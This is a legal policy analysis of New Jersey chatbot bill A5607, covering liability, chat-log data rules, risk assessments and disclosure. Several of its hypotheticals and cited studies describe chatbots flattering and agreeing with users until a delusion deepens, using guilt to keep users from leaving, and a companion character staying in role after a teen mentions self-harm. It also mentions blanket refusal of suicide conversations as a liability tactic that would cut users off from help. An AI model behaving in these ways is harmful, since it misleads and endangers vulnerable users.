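According to the official statement in Pizarro, A5607 would treat a chatbot as a product in product liability actions and give its provider a duty to ensure that its use does not injure users. Giella reports that a provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care or did not distribute the chatbot directly to the user.

Under one reading, the defect reading, these sentences put chatbots under the 1987 Act and leave the rest of it in place. The Act defines "product liability action" and makes a manufacturer liable in such an action "only if" the plaintiff proves a defect. The official statement does not mention any repeal of that requirement by A5607.

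The sentence about reasonable care fits this reading well. Under current law, reasonable care is no defense to a strict liability claim once the plaintiff has proved a defect, and the injured person needs no contract with the manufacturer. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the summary of injury law that the Florida court used in *Garcia*, includes almost the same two provisions in its strict liability rule, which applies only to defective products. If the drafters borrowed these provisions, they may have meant to borrow the rule as well.

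Assemblyman Joe Danielsen, a sponsor of A5607 and chair of the committee that approved it, similarly said that the bill was "explicitly making it a product under the liability framework", which suggests he had the existing framework in mind. A court might give his statement some weight if it found the clause ambiguous.

On the any-injury reading, the duty clause creates a new kind of liability alongside the Act. New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-2 Design Defect* (2010), a standard instruction that judges read to juries, describes a manufacturer's duty as making a product that is "reasonably safe". A duty to *ensure* that use causes no injury is much stricter. This reading is supported by courts' practice of trying not to treat any part of a statute as redundant. If plaintiffs still had to prove a defect, the duty would add little to the sentence classifying chatbots as products. Courts also tend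 to prefer a later, specific statute to an earlier, general one.

The model bill supports this reading more clearly. It makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user through the use of its chatbot", with the conditions about care and distribution attached. Giella's account follows that sentence closely, but neither Giella nor the official statement quotes the words "any injury" from A5607. If A5607 contains those words, the any-injury reading is much stronger.

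New Jersey has some liability of this kind. A dog's owner must generally pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had no reason to expect it, but legislators wrote that rule explicitly into the dog bite statute. The any-injury reading could also lead to strange results. Someone who cuts a hand while following a chatbot's sound recipe has, in a sense, been injured through its use. A judge would probably reject that lawsuit by holding that the chatbot was not the legal cause, but the example still gives courts a reason to doubt that legislators meant to drop the defect requirement without mentioning it.

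The two readings also differ for people who were not using the chatbot. Under the existing Act, a manufacturer owes its duty to foreseeable users and to others who may reasonably be expected to come into contact with the product. Soelberg's mother might be in the second group, but A5607's new duty would not cover her.

Legislators could settle the main dispute with a one-sentence amendment. They could adopt the defect reading by requiring a plaintiff to prove a defect under section 2A:58C-2 and stating that the Act's defenses apply. They could adopt the any-injury reading by making a provider liable whether or not its chatbot is defective, notwithstanding the Act. In either case, they should also define "injury" and state whether a negligence claim survives.

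The Illinois General Assembly has considered a clearer version of the clause, which makes chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions". This wording points toward the defect reading. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3590, avoids most of the problem by listing the grounds for a lawsuit, as Warnick (2026) explains in *Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability for a New Generation of Products*. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have to prove a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty.

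### The two injured users

The hospitalized adult has suffered harm on either reading. The Act covers mental anguish and emotional harm, and ten days in a hospital would surely count as an "injury" under A5607. He would have more trouble proving causation. He had the suspicion before he mentioned it to the assistant, and the lab would argue that he was already becoming ill.

Under the defect reading, he would have to connect his illness to a particular flaw, not just show that he got worse while using the assistant. He would need evidence, probably from a psychiatrist, that an assistant less inclined to agree with him would have made a real difference. Under the any-injury reading, he could argue that the conversations as a whole made him ill, without identifying a flaw. The lab could still argue that he would have ended up in the hospital anyway.

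He would have better evidence than many injured people do. His chat log records what he believed each night and how the assistant replied, and his sister can say when he stopped sleeping and going to work. If the delusion grew after the assistant began helping him find messages, the dates would support his case. The log could also hurt his case if it shows that he had the whole theory worked out before the chats began.

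The lab might blame him for continuing. New Jersey ordinarily reduces an award by the plaintiff's share of the fault, and a plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendants receives nothing. But in product cases, according to New Jersey Courts, a consumer's conduct counts against them only if they "intentionally proceeded in the face of the known danger". A man who has lost his grip on reality is very unlikely to have understood that danger. This limit is less certain to apply under the any-injury reading, because the rule's "known danger" is the danger of a defect.

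The 15-year-old has a stronger design claim. Her lawyers could propose a character that drops its role when a user writes about self-harm and directs her to a crisis line. This is plainly feasible, and the app would keep most of its appeal. The company might argue that affection is the whole purpose of a companion app and that everyone who downloads one knows this. But her complaint would be about how the character responded when she wrote about hurting herself, and an ordinary 15-year-old would not expect that response.

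The company would also argue that she caused the injury by harming herself. Courts often treat a deliberate act as breaking the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. She would answer that self-harm was exactly the danger that made the design unsafe. Evidence about her life before she downloaded the app would matter too, as it does in OpenAI's defense to the Raine case. A jury could find that the app was one substantial cause among several.

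Her chat logs, the best evidence of what the character wrote, could be deleted before she sues. New Jersey allows two years to sue over a personal injury, according to MWL's *Statute of Limitations*, a law firm's summary of the deadlines. For a child, that period generally begins at 18, so she could wait until she was 20. But A5607 would make the company delete her chat logs after two years unless another law required it to keep them. If she had not downloaded them and nobody had told the company to expect a lawsuit, the logs could be gone before she turned 18.

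### The $600 refund

Under the defect reading, the airline customer would almost certainly lose a product liability lawsuit, even if she could prove that the bot had a defect. She suffered no physical or emotional harm, and her $600 loss did not result from any.

She could still sue the airline for giving her false information, without relying on product law. Her loss is not "harm" under the Act, so the Act probably would not replace her other claims. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger for negligent misrepresentation after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares.

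On the any-injury reading, the clause's scope depends on what "injury" means. Lawyers sometimes use the word for any invasion of a legal right, including one that causes only financial loss. In a clause about products, a court would more likely take it to mean harm to a person. Legislators elsewhere have mentioned financial loss explicitly when they wanted to cover it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), a pending bill, would stop a company from disclaiming liability when its chatbot's misleading information results in "financial loss or other demonstrable harm".

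A New York bill with similar wording, *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), would fit her case even better. It would let a company avoid liability by correcting the information and curing the harm within thirty days of notice, so the airline could refund the $600 and end the matter. A5607's liability clause would give the airline no comparable incentive.

### When one company makes the model and another deploys it

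Two of the three examples could involve more than one company, because the airline rents its model from a lab and the companion app's maker may do the same. Who pays would depend on which company counts as a manufacturer or seller, what each one did, and the terms of their contract.

The Act treats anyone who designs or makes "any product or component of a product" as a manufacturer (*Section 2A:58C-8* of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023). A lab that supplies the model for a companion app could well qualify. The company that writes the character's instructions and builds the app would also be a manufacturer, because it designed the finished product. The 15-year-old could sue both, but she would have to connect the defect to each. If the lab's model normally directs users to help and the app's instructions stopped it from doing so, most of the blame should fall on the app's company.

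The airline could argue that it is not a seller at all. The Act defines a seller as someone who sells, distributes or otherwise supplies a product "in the course of a business conducted for that purpose". The airline's business is flying people, and it offers its help desk for free. A5607 would apparently remove this argument, since it covers businesses that merely make a chatbot available.

The Act also protects sellers who did not make the product. Under section 2A:58C-9, a seller can generally be released from strict liability claims by filing a sworn statement that identifies the manufacturer. This protection does not apply if the seller had significant control over the feature that caused the harm, or knew or should have known of the defect. It also does not apply if the injured person has no realistic way to collect from the manufacturer, for instance because the manufacturer is bankrupt.

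Under the defect reading, the shop that resells chatbot subscriptions could probably use this rule, but the companion app could not if its own instructions shaped the character. Under the any-injury reading, A5607's clause might override the protection and leave the shop as exposed to liability as the lab, because the clause would make a provider liable even without a direct sale.

Under New Jersey's rule for dividing damages, a defendant with at least 60 percent of the responsibility may have to pay the whole award, while the others pay only their own shares. Suppose a jury awards the girl $1 million and finds the app company 70 percent responsible and the lab 30 percent. She could collect the full $1 million from the app company, but no more than $300,000 from the lab. If the app company has only $200,000, she receives $500,000 in total.

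A jury can assign these percentages by comparing the two companies' parts in a defect. Under the any-injury reading, the jury has much less to compare, because neither company needs to have done anything wrong. Legislators elsewhere have proposed a starting point for dividing liability. Illinois's SB 3590 would treat a deployer, the business that puts someone else's AI system to use, as a developer if it makes a material and substantial change to the system, Warnick notes. The federal AI LEAD Act would also extend liability to deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system. Under rules like these, an airline that used a lab's model as supplied would be less exposed to liability than an app company that rewrote the model's personality.

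In practice, contracts would largely determine which company finally bears the cost of a lawsuit. A large lab could require each business customer to cover that cost, and a small app company would have little power to refuse. Such a contract would not limit whom the girl can sue, and a promise from an insolvent app company would be worth nothing to the lab.

### Who should bear the cost of injuries

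The usual economic argument for strict liability is that the party best able to prevent an injury should pay for it. A chatbot provider can test its model, study thousands of conversations and change the design for everyone, while a user sees only one conversation. EPIC's *New Jersey Wants "Accountable" Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* (2026) makes a less theoretical case for a strong liability rule, arguing that many major companies "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits".

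A hypothetical example illustrates what strict liability adds to negligence. A companion app could prevent ten serious injuries a year, each costing $400,000, with a $2 million safeguard. The safeguard is worth installing because it would avoid $4 million in harm, but a company that never pays for injuries would save $2 million by leaving it out. Both negligence and strict liability would push the company to install it if injured users can prove their cases.

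Now suppose five more injuries happen each year despite the safeguard, and no affordable design would prevent them. Under negligence, users bear that $2 million, and they probably would on the defect reading too, because it is hard to call a product defective when there is no better alternative. On the any-injury reading, the company pays, so it would have to raise its prices or drop its riskiest features. The argument is that if users would not pay enough to cover the injuries, the service was costing more than it was worth.

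The best reply is that someone other than the provider can sometimes prevent the harm more easily. The adult's sister could see that he had stopped sleeping, which the lab could not. Courts will also make mistakes about causation, because many people who are already unwell use chatbots. A company that has to pay for illnesses it did not cause has an incentive to avoid vulnerable users rather than make its product safer for them. The rules on comparative fault and causation reduce this problem, but only as far as juries can apply them accurately.

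Opponents also argue that strict liability would deter useful services. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Illinois legislators that existing negligence and fraud laws punish bad actors "without punishing responsible developers". Under strict liability, a provider would pay for the users its chatbot harms but earn nothing extra for those it helps. If a chatbot talks twenty people out of hurting themselves and makes five others worse, its provider faces five lawsuits. The provider's lawyers might advise it to have the chatbot refuse all conversations about suicide, and the twenty would lose that help.

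This argument is strong against the any-injury reading but fairly weak against the defect reading. Under the risk-utility test, the company could cite the twenty to the jury as evidence of the chatbot's usefulness. It would lose only if a better design could have spared some of the five without giving up much of that benefit. Having the chatbot refuse all such conversations might not protect the company either, since a chatbot that abandons a suicidal user could be defective.

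Legislators could also reduce liability for companies that accept outside review. The 1987 Act, for example, generally protects manufacturers of medical products from punitive damages if the US Food and Drug Administration approved the product. This protection depends on a substantive review, so in *Hrymoc v. Ethicon* (2023) the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to extend it to implants that the agency had cleared only because they resembled older ones. A5607 would require monthly risk assessments, but the official statement describes no reduction in liability for providers that do them well.

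## What providers could and could not do with chat logs

A5607's data rules combine outright bans, requirements for user consent, and duties. The official statement that Pizarro reproduced describes some of these rules only vaguely. For example, it mentions restrictions on the use of logs "under certain circumstances regarding advertisements" without listing the circumstances. EPIC's January model bill is the best guide to such phrases because A5607 follows it closely elsewhere, but New Jersey's drafters may have changed the details.

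### An assistant that reads a calendar

A provider could use personal data from outside the conversation to shape an answer only if the user had given affirmative consent and the data was necessary to fulfill the user's express request.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a weekend in Chicago. If she types in the dates she is free, those dates are input data and the rule doesn't apply. If the assistant opens her calendar to find a free weekend, she must have agreed to that beforehand. Under the model bill, the provider would have to ask for her consent in a separate notice written in plain language, and make refusing as easy as agreeing. Accepting general terms of use would not count as consent.

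Using her calendar must also be necessary to fulfill her request. A strict judge might hold that it wasn't, since the assistant could have asked for her dates, but a request to "find a weekend when I'm free" should be enough to make it necessary. If the assistant also used a cardiology appointment in the calendar to suggest travel insurance, it would probably break the rule, because nothing she asked for required that information.

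The rule would require consent even for ordinary features. A chatbot would need it before using a phone's location to answer a question about today's weather. An airline's bot would need it before looking up a customer's booking, although most customers would expect the bot to do that. If users constantly see consent requests, many will agree without reading them.

EPIC's main target is "manipulative companion-like features", such as a character that draws on a teenager's social media posts to seem closer to her. The rule would restrict that use of her posts, but the character could probably still use what she typed in earlier chats, because that is input data. A note the app inferred from those chats, such as "lonely on weekends", is harder to classify. The model bill counts inferences as personal data, so the rule may cover the note even though it came from her own messages.

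### An advertisement chosen from a conversation about insomnia

The model bill would ban providers from using a chat log to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, even if the user had agreed. For example, a provider could not show a user a mattress advertisement because she told the chatbot she had barely slept for a week. Giella confirms that A5607 would restrict the use of logs for advertising, but does not confirm that it contains all of these bans or that it lacks an exception for consent.

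The provider could still show her an advertisement that every user sees. It could apparently also choose an advertisement based on her purchases elsewhere, because the advertising clause covers only chat logs. If she asked which mattress to buy, the chatbot could recommend one as long as the manufacturer had not paid for the recommendation. Under the model bill, that payment would make the recommendation an advertisement, even though she had asked for it.

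The ban on using a log to decide *whether* to advertise could unintentionally stop a provider from withholding advertisements only from conversations about suicide. To do that, the provider has to check what each conversation is about, and the model bill's wording appears to prohibit that check. The provider would have to show advertisements in all conversations or in none. An exception for withholding advertisements would solve the problem.

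### Training, profiling and children's data

A5607 appears to require an adult's consent before a provider trains on their chat logs, since a provider could not punish a user for refusing, according to the official statement. The model bill defines training as using input data to modify a model, but excludes changes that address risks to users. Under that definition, a lab could use the hospitalized adult's log to make its assistant less likely to reinforce delusions, even if he had refused consent.

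The bill would ban providers from profiling users unless a user's request requires it. For example, a user could ask a chatbot to guess their personality type, but the provider could not then use the result to keep them talking longer. The official statement confirms the ban on using such a classification. The model bill also bans creating one, except for user safety.

Giella reports that A5607 would restrict the use of children's personal data but gives no details. The model bill bans training on the data of users under 18 if the provider knows or should know their age. It also requires a parent's consent to process a child's chat log for any purpose, and each state chooses whether this rule covers users under 13 or under 18.

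The choice of age matters because "processing" includes using and storing data, and a chatbot cannot answer a message without using it. If New Jersey chose 18, the 15-year-old could not lawfully use the companion app without a parent's permission. If it chose 13, she could use the app without that permission, but the company could not train on her messages.

### Sale, storage and access

According to the official statement, A5607 would ban providers from selling chat logs. The model bill defines a sale as an exchange for money or anything else of value, but lets providers share logs with contractors who process them on the provider's behalf. It has no exception for mergers, so a small company that sold its whole business, including its logs, might need legal advice about whether it had broken the rule.

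New Jersey already restricts some sales of this kind. In June 2026, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law on data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The law sets annual registration fees of up to $1.5 million (McGowan, 2026, *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker Law*). It also immediately limited any business's sales of sensitive personal data to brokers, according to *New Jersey's Summer Surprise* (2026). A5607 would ban the sale of a chat log to anyone, whether or not the log was sensitive.

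Data rules in other states' chatbot bills range from encryption requirements to bans on selling logs or using input data for advertising, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). A smaller group of bills would restrict training on minors' data.

The bill bars providers from storing chat logs for more than two years. The official statement does not specify whether that period starts with each message or at the end of the conversation, and it has no exception for users who want to keep their logs. A novelist who drafted a book with an assistant would have to download the early chapters before the provider deleted them.

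Providers would have to let users download their chat logs at any time. The official statement describes this as a duty to "retain" logs in a usable format. This is more likely loose wording than a requirement to keep every log, since the model bill gives users access only to logs that the provider has kept. A requirement to keep every log would rule out temporary chats, which providers delete soon after they end.

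Providers would also have to run a data security program suited to the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold. A companion app with thousands of intimate conversations would need stronger protection than a bot that answers questions about baggage.

A5607 would ban retaliation against users who download their logs or refuse consent to training. The model bill's examples of retaliation include refusing service, charging more and providing a worse product. A provider could not offer a free plan only to people who let it train on their chats.

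### What New Jersey's privacy law already requires

The New Jersey Data Privacy Act took effect on January 15, 2025, according to Recording Law's *New Jersey AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. The Act generally applies to businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 New Jersey consumers, or 25,000 if they earn money from selling it. A companion app with 5,000 users in the state would usually fall outside the Act, but A5607 would cover it.

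The table compares the two. The A5607 entries on advertising, training and children's data rely partly on the model bill.

| Practice | A5607 | New Jersey Data Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Using outside personal data in answers | Consent, and only if a request requires it | Consent for sensitive data, such as health conditions |
| Advertising based on chats | Ban | Right to opt out only of advertising based on activity across unrelated sites and apps |
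| Training on adults' chats | Consent | No specific rule |
| Profiling | Ban beyond what a request requires | Right to opt out if it supports significant decisions, such as those about loans |
| Children's data | Ban on training under 18; a parent's consent for younger users | A parent's consent under 13; the user's own consent from 13 to 16 for sale, targeted advertising and some profiling |
| Selling chat logs | Ban | Right to opt out; consent for sensitive data |
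| Keeping chat logs | Ban after two years | No fixed limit |
| Access | Duty to allow downloads at any time | Right to request a copy |
| Security | Duty | Duty |
| Retaliation | Ban, for refusing training or downloading logs | Ban, for using rights under the Act |

A5607 would replace a right to opt out with a ban, most clearly for sales of data. Under the Act, a business may sell ordinary personal data until the consumer objects, so people who never find the opt-out setting have little protection. A5607's ban would protect them without requiring them to do anything.

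The change for advertising would be larger than the table might suggest, because the Act's right to opt out does not cover advertisements that a company chooses from activity on its own service. A user who discussed hiking with a chatbot could not use the Act to stop the provider from showing her advertisements for boots. The insomnia conversation may reveal a health condition, in which case the provider would need her consent to process that information. If A5607 follows the model bill, it would ban advertisements based on either conversation.

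### What four large companies would have to change

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic would have to change how they handle consumers' chats. The practices described below are based on policies the companies had announced by February 2026 and may have revised since.

Meta would probably have to change the most. EPIC names it as a company that already uses chats to target advertisements. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose posts and advertisements on its platforms, and it did not let US users opt out. It excluded some sensitive subjects, including health, so its policy should have prevented advertisements based on a chat about insomnia. But it could use a chat about hiking to advertise boots, which the model bill, as worded, would prohibit. Meta would also need adults' consent before training on their chats.

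OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matched ads to the subject of the conversation but kept them away from subjects such as health and politics. The model bill's wording would require OpenAI to stop both the matching and the check for sensitive subjects. OpenAI also trained on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and it kept saved chats until the user deleted them. The model bill would require it to ask permission before training on chats and to delete old chats itself.

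Google's Gemini assistant deleted saved chats after 18 months by default, which is within the bill's limit. But users could choose to keep them longer, and Google kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. Google would have to end both practices. It also used one setting for saving chats and for training on them, so users who refused training lost their chat history as well. The bill bans giving such users a worse service, so Google would probably have to split the setting in two.

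In August 2025, Anthropic asked Claude users whether it could train on their chats. The switch for giving permission was set to yes by default, and Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user agreed. Anthropic would have to cut that period to two years and, under the model bill's definition of consent, leave the switch off until the user turned it on. The advertising rule would change little for Anthropic, because it promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads.

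### Deleted logs and later lawsuits

The two-year limit would generally require the company to delete the 15-year-old's log when she was 17, three years before her deadline to sue. The five-year limit in EPIC's June model bill would have let the company keep it until she was 20.

The gap would be shorter for adults. Suppose the hospitalized man first mentioned coded messages on January 10 and entered the hospital on March 1. He would have about two years from March 1 to sue. But if the storage period ran from the date of each chat message, the lab would have to delete his first conversations by January 10 of the second year. Those conversations would show how firmly he believed in the coded messages before the assistant encouraged him.

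Supporters can point to the exception for logs that the law requires a provider to keep. A company that has reason to expect a lawsuit generally must preserve relevant evidence, and a court would probably treat that duty as a legal requirement. A letter from the girl's parents soon after her injury should therefore protect her log. But her parents would have no reason to write one if they did not know what she was discussing with the app.

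Users could also save evidence by exercising their right to download logs, though few 15-year-olds in a crisis would think to do so. The bill's official statement gives this right to the user and does not mention parents or the families of users who have died. In cases like those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, the family might need a court order to get the log.

Deleting chat logs could also hurt providers. OpenAI's defense in the Raine case relies on what Adam Raine told ChatGPT and how often it directed him to seek help. But injured users would usually lose more, because they have to prove their case.

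Legislators could require companies to keep children's logs until the user turned 20, but this would mean storing many children's private conversations for the sake of the few who sue. A better amendment would let users keep their own logs longer and require a provider to preserve a log once it learned of a serious injury. The provider should not have to search all its logs for injuries, because that would create the kind of monitoring that privacy critics fear.

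### Would liability lead to more monitoring and age checks?

Reclaim the Net, a website that campaigns against censorship and online surveillance, published an article on A5607 with a headline ending "But At What Privacy Cost?" EPIC reposted the article in November 2026. The objection is that a company liable for users' injuries has a reason to analyze their most private conversations for warning signs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raises the same concern about California's SB 243, under which companies may have to monitor chats to find suicidal users and may end up storing sensitive information about their mental health.

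How much monitoring a provider needs depends on the harm. The companion app could respond to the 15-year-old's message about self-harm by dropping the character and directing her to a crisis line. It has to process the message anyway, so it would not need to create a separate record. The adult's delusion grew over several weeks, and a check on any single conversation might miss it. To notice it, the lab would have to connect many nights of chats, which would create something like a file on his mental state.

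Supporters' best reply is that the data rules would bar the lab from selling the chat logs and, under the model bill, from using them to choose advertisements. According to EPIC, its representative Kara Williams told the Assembly committee that A5607 would limit providers' ability to continue "exploiting users' personal data". This is a good answer to the fear of commercial misuse, but the logs could still leak or interest the police. The model bill's warrant rule would limit police access, but the official statement does not mention it.

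If a provider has special duties toward users whom it "should know" are children, its safest course may be to check everyone's age, which could mean asking adults for identity documents or face scans. A New York bill, S 5668, would combine age verification with strict liability for some cases of self-harm by minors, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. The official statement on A5607 does not mention an age verification requirement.

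The model bill's test depends on "objective circumstances", which supporters could interpret as information the provider already has. A girl who keeps asking for help with ninth-grade homework is probably a minor, and a provider can see that without a face scan. EPIC's lawyers favored a similar approach in testimony for a different New Jersey bill. *NJ AADC Written Testimony* (Iorio, Bernstein and Williams, 2026) describes judging whether a consumer is a minor without collecting extra information to estimate age.

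A company may check ages even if the law does not require it. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behavior, and adults mistaken for minors could correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. A5607 would strengthen companies' existing incentive to check ages. Legislators could weaken that incentive by stating that a provider meets its duty if it acts on the signs of age it already sees, and that it need not collect more information.

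## Monthly risk assessments, manipulative design and claims of professional advice

A5607 would make chatbot providers check every month whether their chatbots might harm users, but New Jersey's attorney general would decide most of what that check involves. The bill does not appear to ban manipulative design, although press coverage describes it as a measure against manipulation. It would stop providers from presenting a chatbot's answers as professional advice.

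### What the attorney general would decide

The official statement that Pizarro reproduced describes the assessments briefly. The table compares it with EPIC's January model bill, which is more explicit about what the rules must contain.

| Question | Official statement on A5607 | January model bill |
|---|---|---|
| How often must a provider assess its chatbot? | Monthly | Monthly |
| Which harms count? | "Risks of harm to users" | The attorney general's rules describe them |
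| How must the provider measure them? | Not mentioned | The rules set the metrics |
| How much risk is too much? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| What must the provider do about a risk? | Mitigate it under the attorney general's rules | Same |
| What must it publish on its website? | "Certain information" about the chatbot | Categories of information that the rules choose |

The lack of a threshold for which risks a company must remove may matter most. Suppose a companion app gives a dangerous answer to two of 100 test messages about self-harm. The attorney general could treat that as a risk the company must remove, a risk it only has to publish, or an acceptable result. A lenient attorney general could let companies meet the duty with a checklist, while a strict one could make them redesign their products. New Jersey's governor appoints the attorney general, so the standard could change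 after an election.

The rules might also take a long time. The governor signed the New Jersey Data Privacy Act in January 2024, but the state did not propose rules under it until June 2025. The official statement on A5607 gives no deadline for the rules. If the bill took effect before they did, providers would apparently have to run assessments without knowing the metrics and would have no specific duty to fix what they found.

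Still, a good reason to leave the details to rules is that an attorney general can usually revise a metric faster than legislators can amend a statute. Ross Barnes, the consultant who supports the product approach, warned Giella against rules that lock in today's technology, "because the capability moves every quarter".

The assessments could also end up as evidence. If the companion app's March assessment showed that its characters stayed in role when users mentioned self-harm, and the company changed nothing, the 15-year-old's lawyers would want that document. This gives a company a reason to fix problems quickly, but also to avoid looking for problems that the rules don't mention, which would be easier if the rules were vague.

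### Does the bill ban manipulative design?

Pizarro writes that A5607 attempts to regulate "manipulative pattern matching behaviors", a phrase that probably refers to profiling. The seven prohibitions listed in the official statement all concern personal data or chat logs, not how a chatbot behaves toward its user.

That silence is not conclusive, because the statement also omits the rule on professional advice. But the January model bill has no ban on manipulative design either. It mentions "dark patterns" (interfaces that impair a user's ability to choose freely) only to make consent obtained through them invalid. EPIC's summary of A5607 after the committee vote mentions limits on training, advertising and profiling but none on design. A5607 therefore almost certainly contains no express ban on manipulative design.

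EPIC argues that the model bill's restrictions on personal data would "significantly reduce" chatbots' ability to use manipulative features. This is true of manipulation that depends on knowing the user, such as when a companion app uses a personality profile to keep the 15-year-old talking.

Much manipulation needs no such information. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps and found that about two in five replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. An app can send the same guilt-inducing message to everyone who tries to leave. It would not need a profile, an advertisement or any data from outside the conversation, so A5607's data rules would not stop it.

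The attorney general could try to restrict such messages through the duty to mitigate risks. A provider would probably object that legislators who wanted to ban a design feature would have written a ban, as legislators in other states have. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) cites bills in Hawaii and Oregon that restrict emotional deception or features that foster dependency, such as rewards for prolonged use. New York's law and the June model bill also limit particular features directly. The attorney general would answer that changing a harmful feature is the most obvious way to mitigate the risk it creates. That argument is reasonable, but an explicit restriction in the bill would be much easier to defend in court.

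Some experts on addictive technology still support the model bill's approach. Bernstein (2026), in *Written Testimony of Gaia Bernstein*, calls companion bots a public health threat and recommends Maryland's SB 827 as a useful tool against it. That bill also follows EPIC's template and, according to EPIC (2026), combines data limits with a duty to assess and mitigate risks. Whether it restrained manipulation would therefore also depend on how well that duty worked.

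### Claims of professional advice

Giella does not quote A5607's rule on professional advice. The model bill's version bans any "term, letter, or phrase" that implies the output comes from a licensed professional, has a professional's endorsement or is equivalent to a professional's work. The ban covers doctors, lawyers, accountants, financial planners and other licensed occupations, and applies to advertising and the app's interface as well as the chatbot's answers.

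Under that wording, a companion app could not offer a character called "Dr. Lee, licensed therapist", and its characters could not claim a license in conversation. A general-purpose assistant could still explain what a drug does or what a lease means. Advertising is harder to judge. If an AI lab truthfully announced that its model had outscored physicians on a diagnostic test, a regulator might argue that the announcement implied the model was equivalent to a doctor.

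The model bill also treats "any representation" that a chat log is confidential as a violation. The aim is presumably to stop users from thinking their chats are protected as they would be with a lawyer or therapist. But read literally, the clause would also stop a provider from truthfully promising a business customer to keep the customer's chats confidential. New Jersey's drafters could avoid this by banning only claims of professional confidentiality.

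A5607's rule on claims of professional advice covers how a chatbot presents its advice, not whether the advice is sound. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose without breaking the rule, as long as nothing suggested that the recommendation came from a doctor or was as good as a doctor's. Someone in New Jersey hurt by the dose would have to rely on the bill's liability clause. A New York bill, S7263, would ban chatbots both from impersonating licensed professionals and from giving substantive answers that harm the user, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

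The rule would do little for the three example users, because the airline's bot, the adult's assistant and the girl's companion did not claim to be licensed professionals. The rule would matter if the girl had chosen a therapist character, since she might then have trusted its replies as treatment.

### A notice that the user is talking to a machine

The model bill would require a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, not a human. The notice must appear before the first answer, every hour after that, and whenever the user asks whether the chatbot is a real person. It must be in the language of the conversation and at least as large as the largest text on the screen.

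Neither the official statement nor Giella mentions this notice in A5607. Both describe "content" requirements, which could include one, but that is weak evidence that the bill requires it. A5607 would be unusual without a notice, because nearly every chatbot bill has one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For example, a Pennsylvania bill would require a notice at the start or every three hours, while a South Carolina bill would require reminders during the conversation.

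Other New Jersey bills would require AI notices. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4732* (2026), which Marisa Sweeney sponsors along with A5607, would make operators of AI companions tell users they are not communicating with a human. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3668* (2026) would require notice when businesses use AI in certain communications with consumers, which might cover the airline's help desk. The state already has a bot disclosure law, which Ungovr's *New Jersey* dates to July 2020. That law covers bots used to deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human, in order to sell something or influence a vote, so it would rarely apply to a companion app that is openly labeled as AI.

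A notice helps a user who has mistaken a bot for a person. But the hospitalized adult presumably knew that his office assistant was software but believed it anyway, and the 15-year-old probably knew that her character was software too. An hourly reminder might interrupt a long session and give her a chance to stop, but it would not change what the character wrote when she mentioned hurting herself.

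### What an assessment could measure

Researchers have already developed tests that an attorney general could adapt. The easiest to repeat every month are tests of how a chatbot answers scripted messages about suicide. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Ryan McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians sort 30 questions into five levels of risk, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between, and the odds of a direct answer to a high-risk question were not statistically different from the odds for a very-low-risk one.

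A provider could automate a test like this and compare the results with last month's. However, each question in the study stood alone. A model that refers a user to a crisis line after a single question may not do so in the middle of a long role-play like the 15-year-old's, so the rules would also need to require tests with long, realistic conversations.

Tests for sycophancy would be more relevant to the hospitalized adult. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than the people did. The study also included two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and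 less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

That last finding should worry a regulator, because a company that judges its chatbot by user ratings could make it more harmful while its scores improve. Ratings alone would therefore be a bad metric. But being too sure of yourself in a quarrel is very different from having a delusion. The experiments make it more plausible that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen false beliefs, but they don't show how often it makes people ill.

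Emotional dependence takes longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. These conditions had mixed effects. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness and dependence, and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

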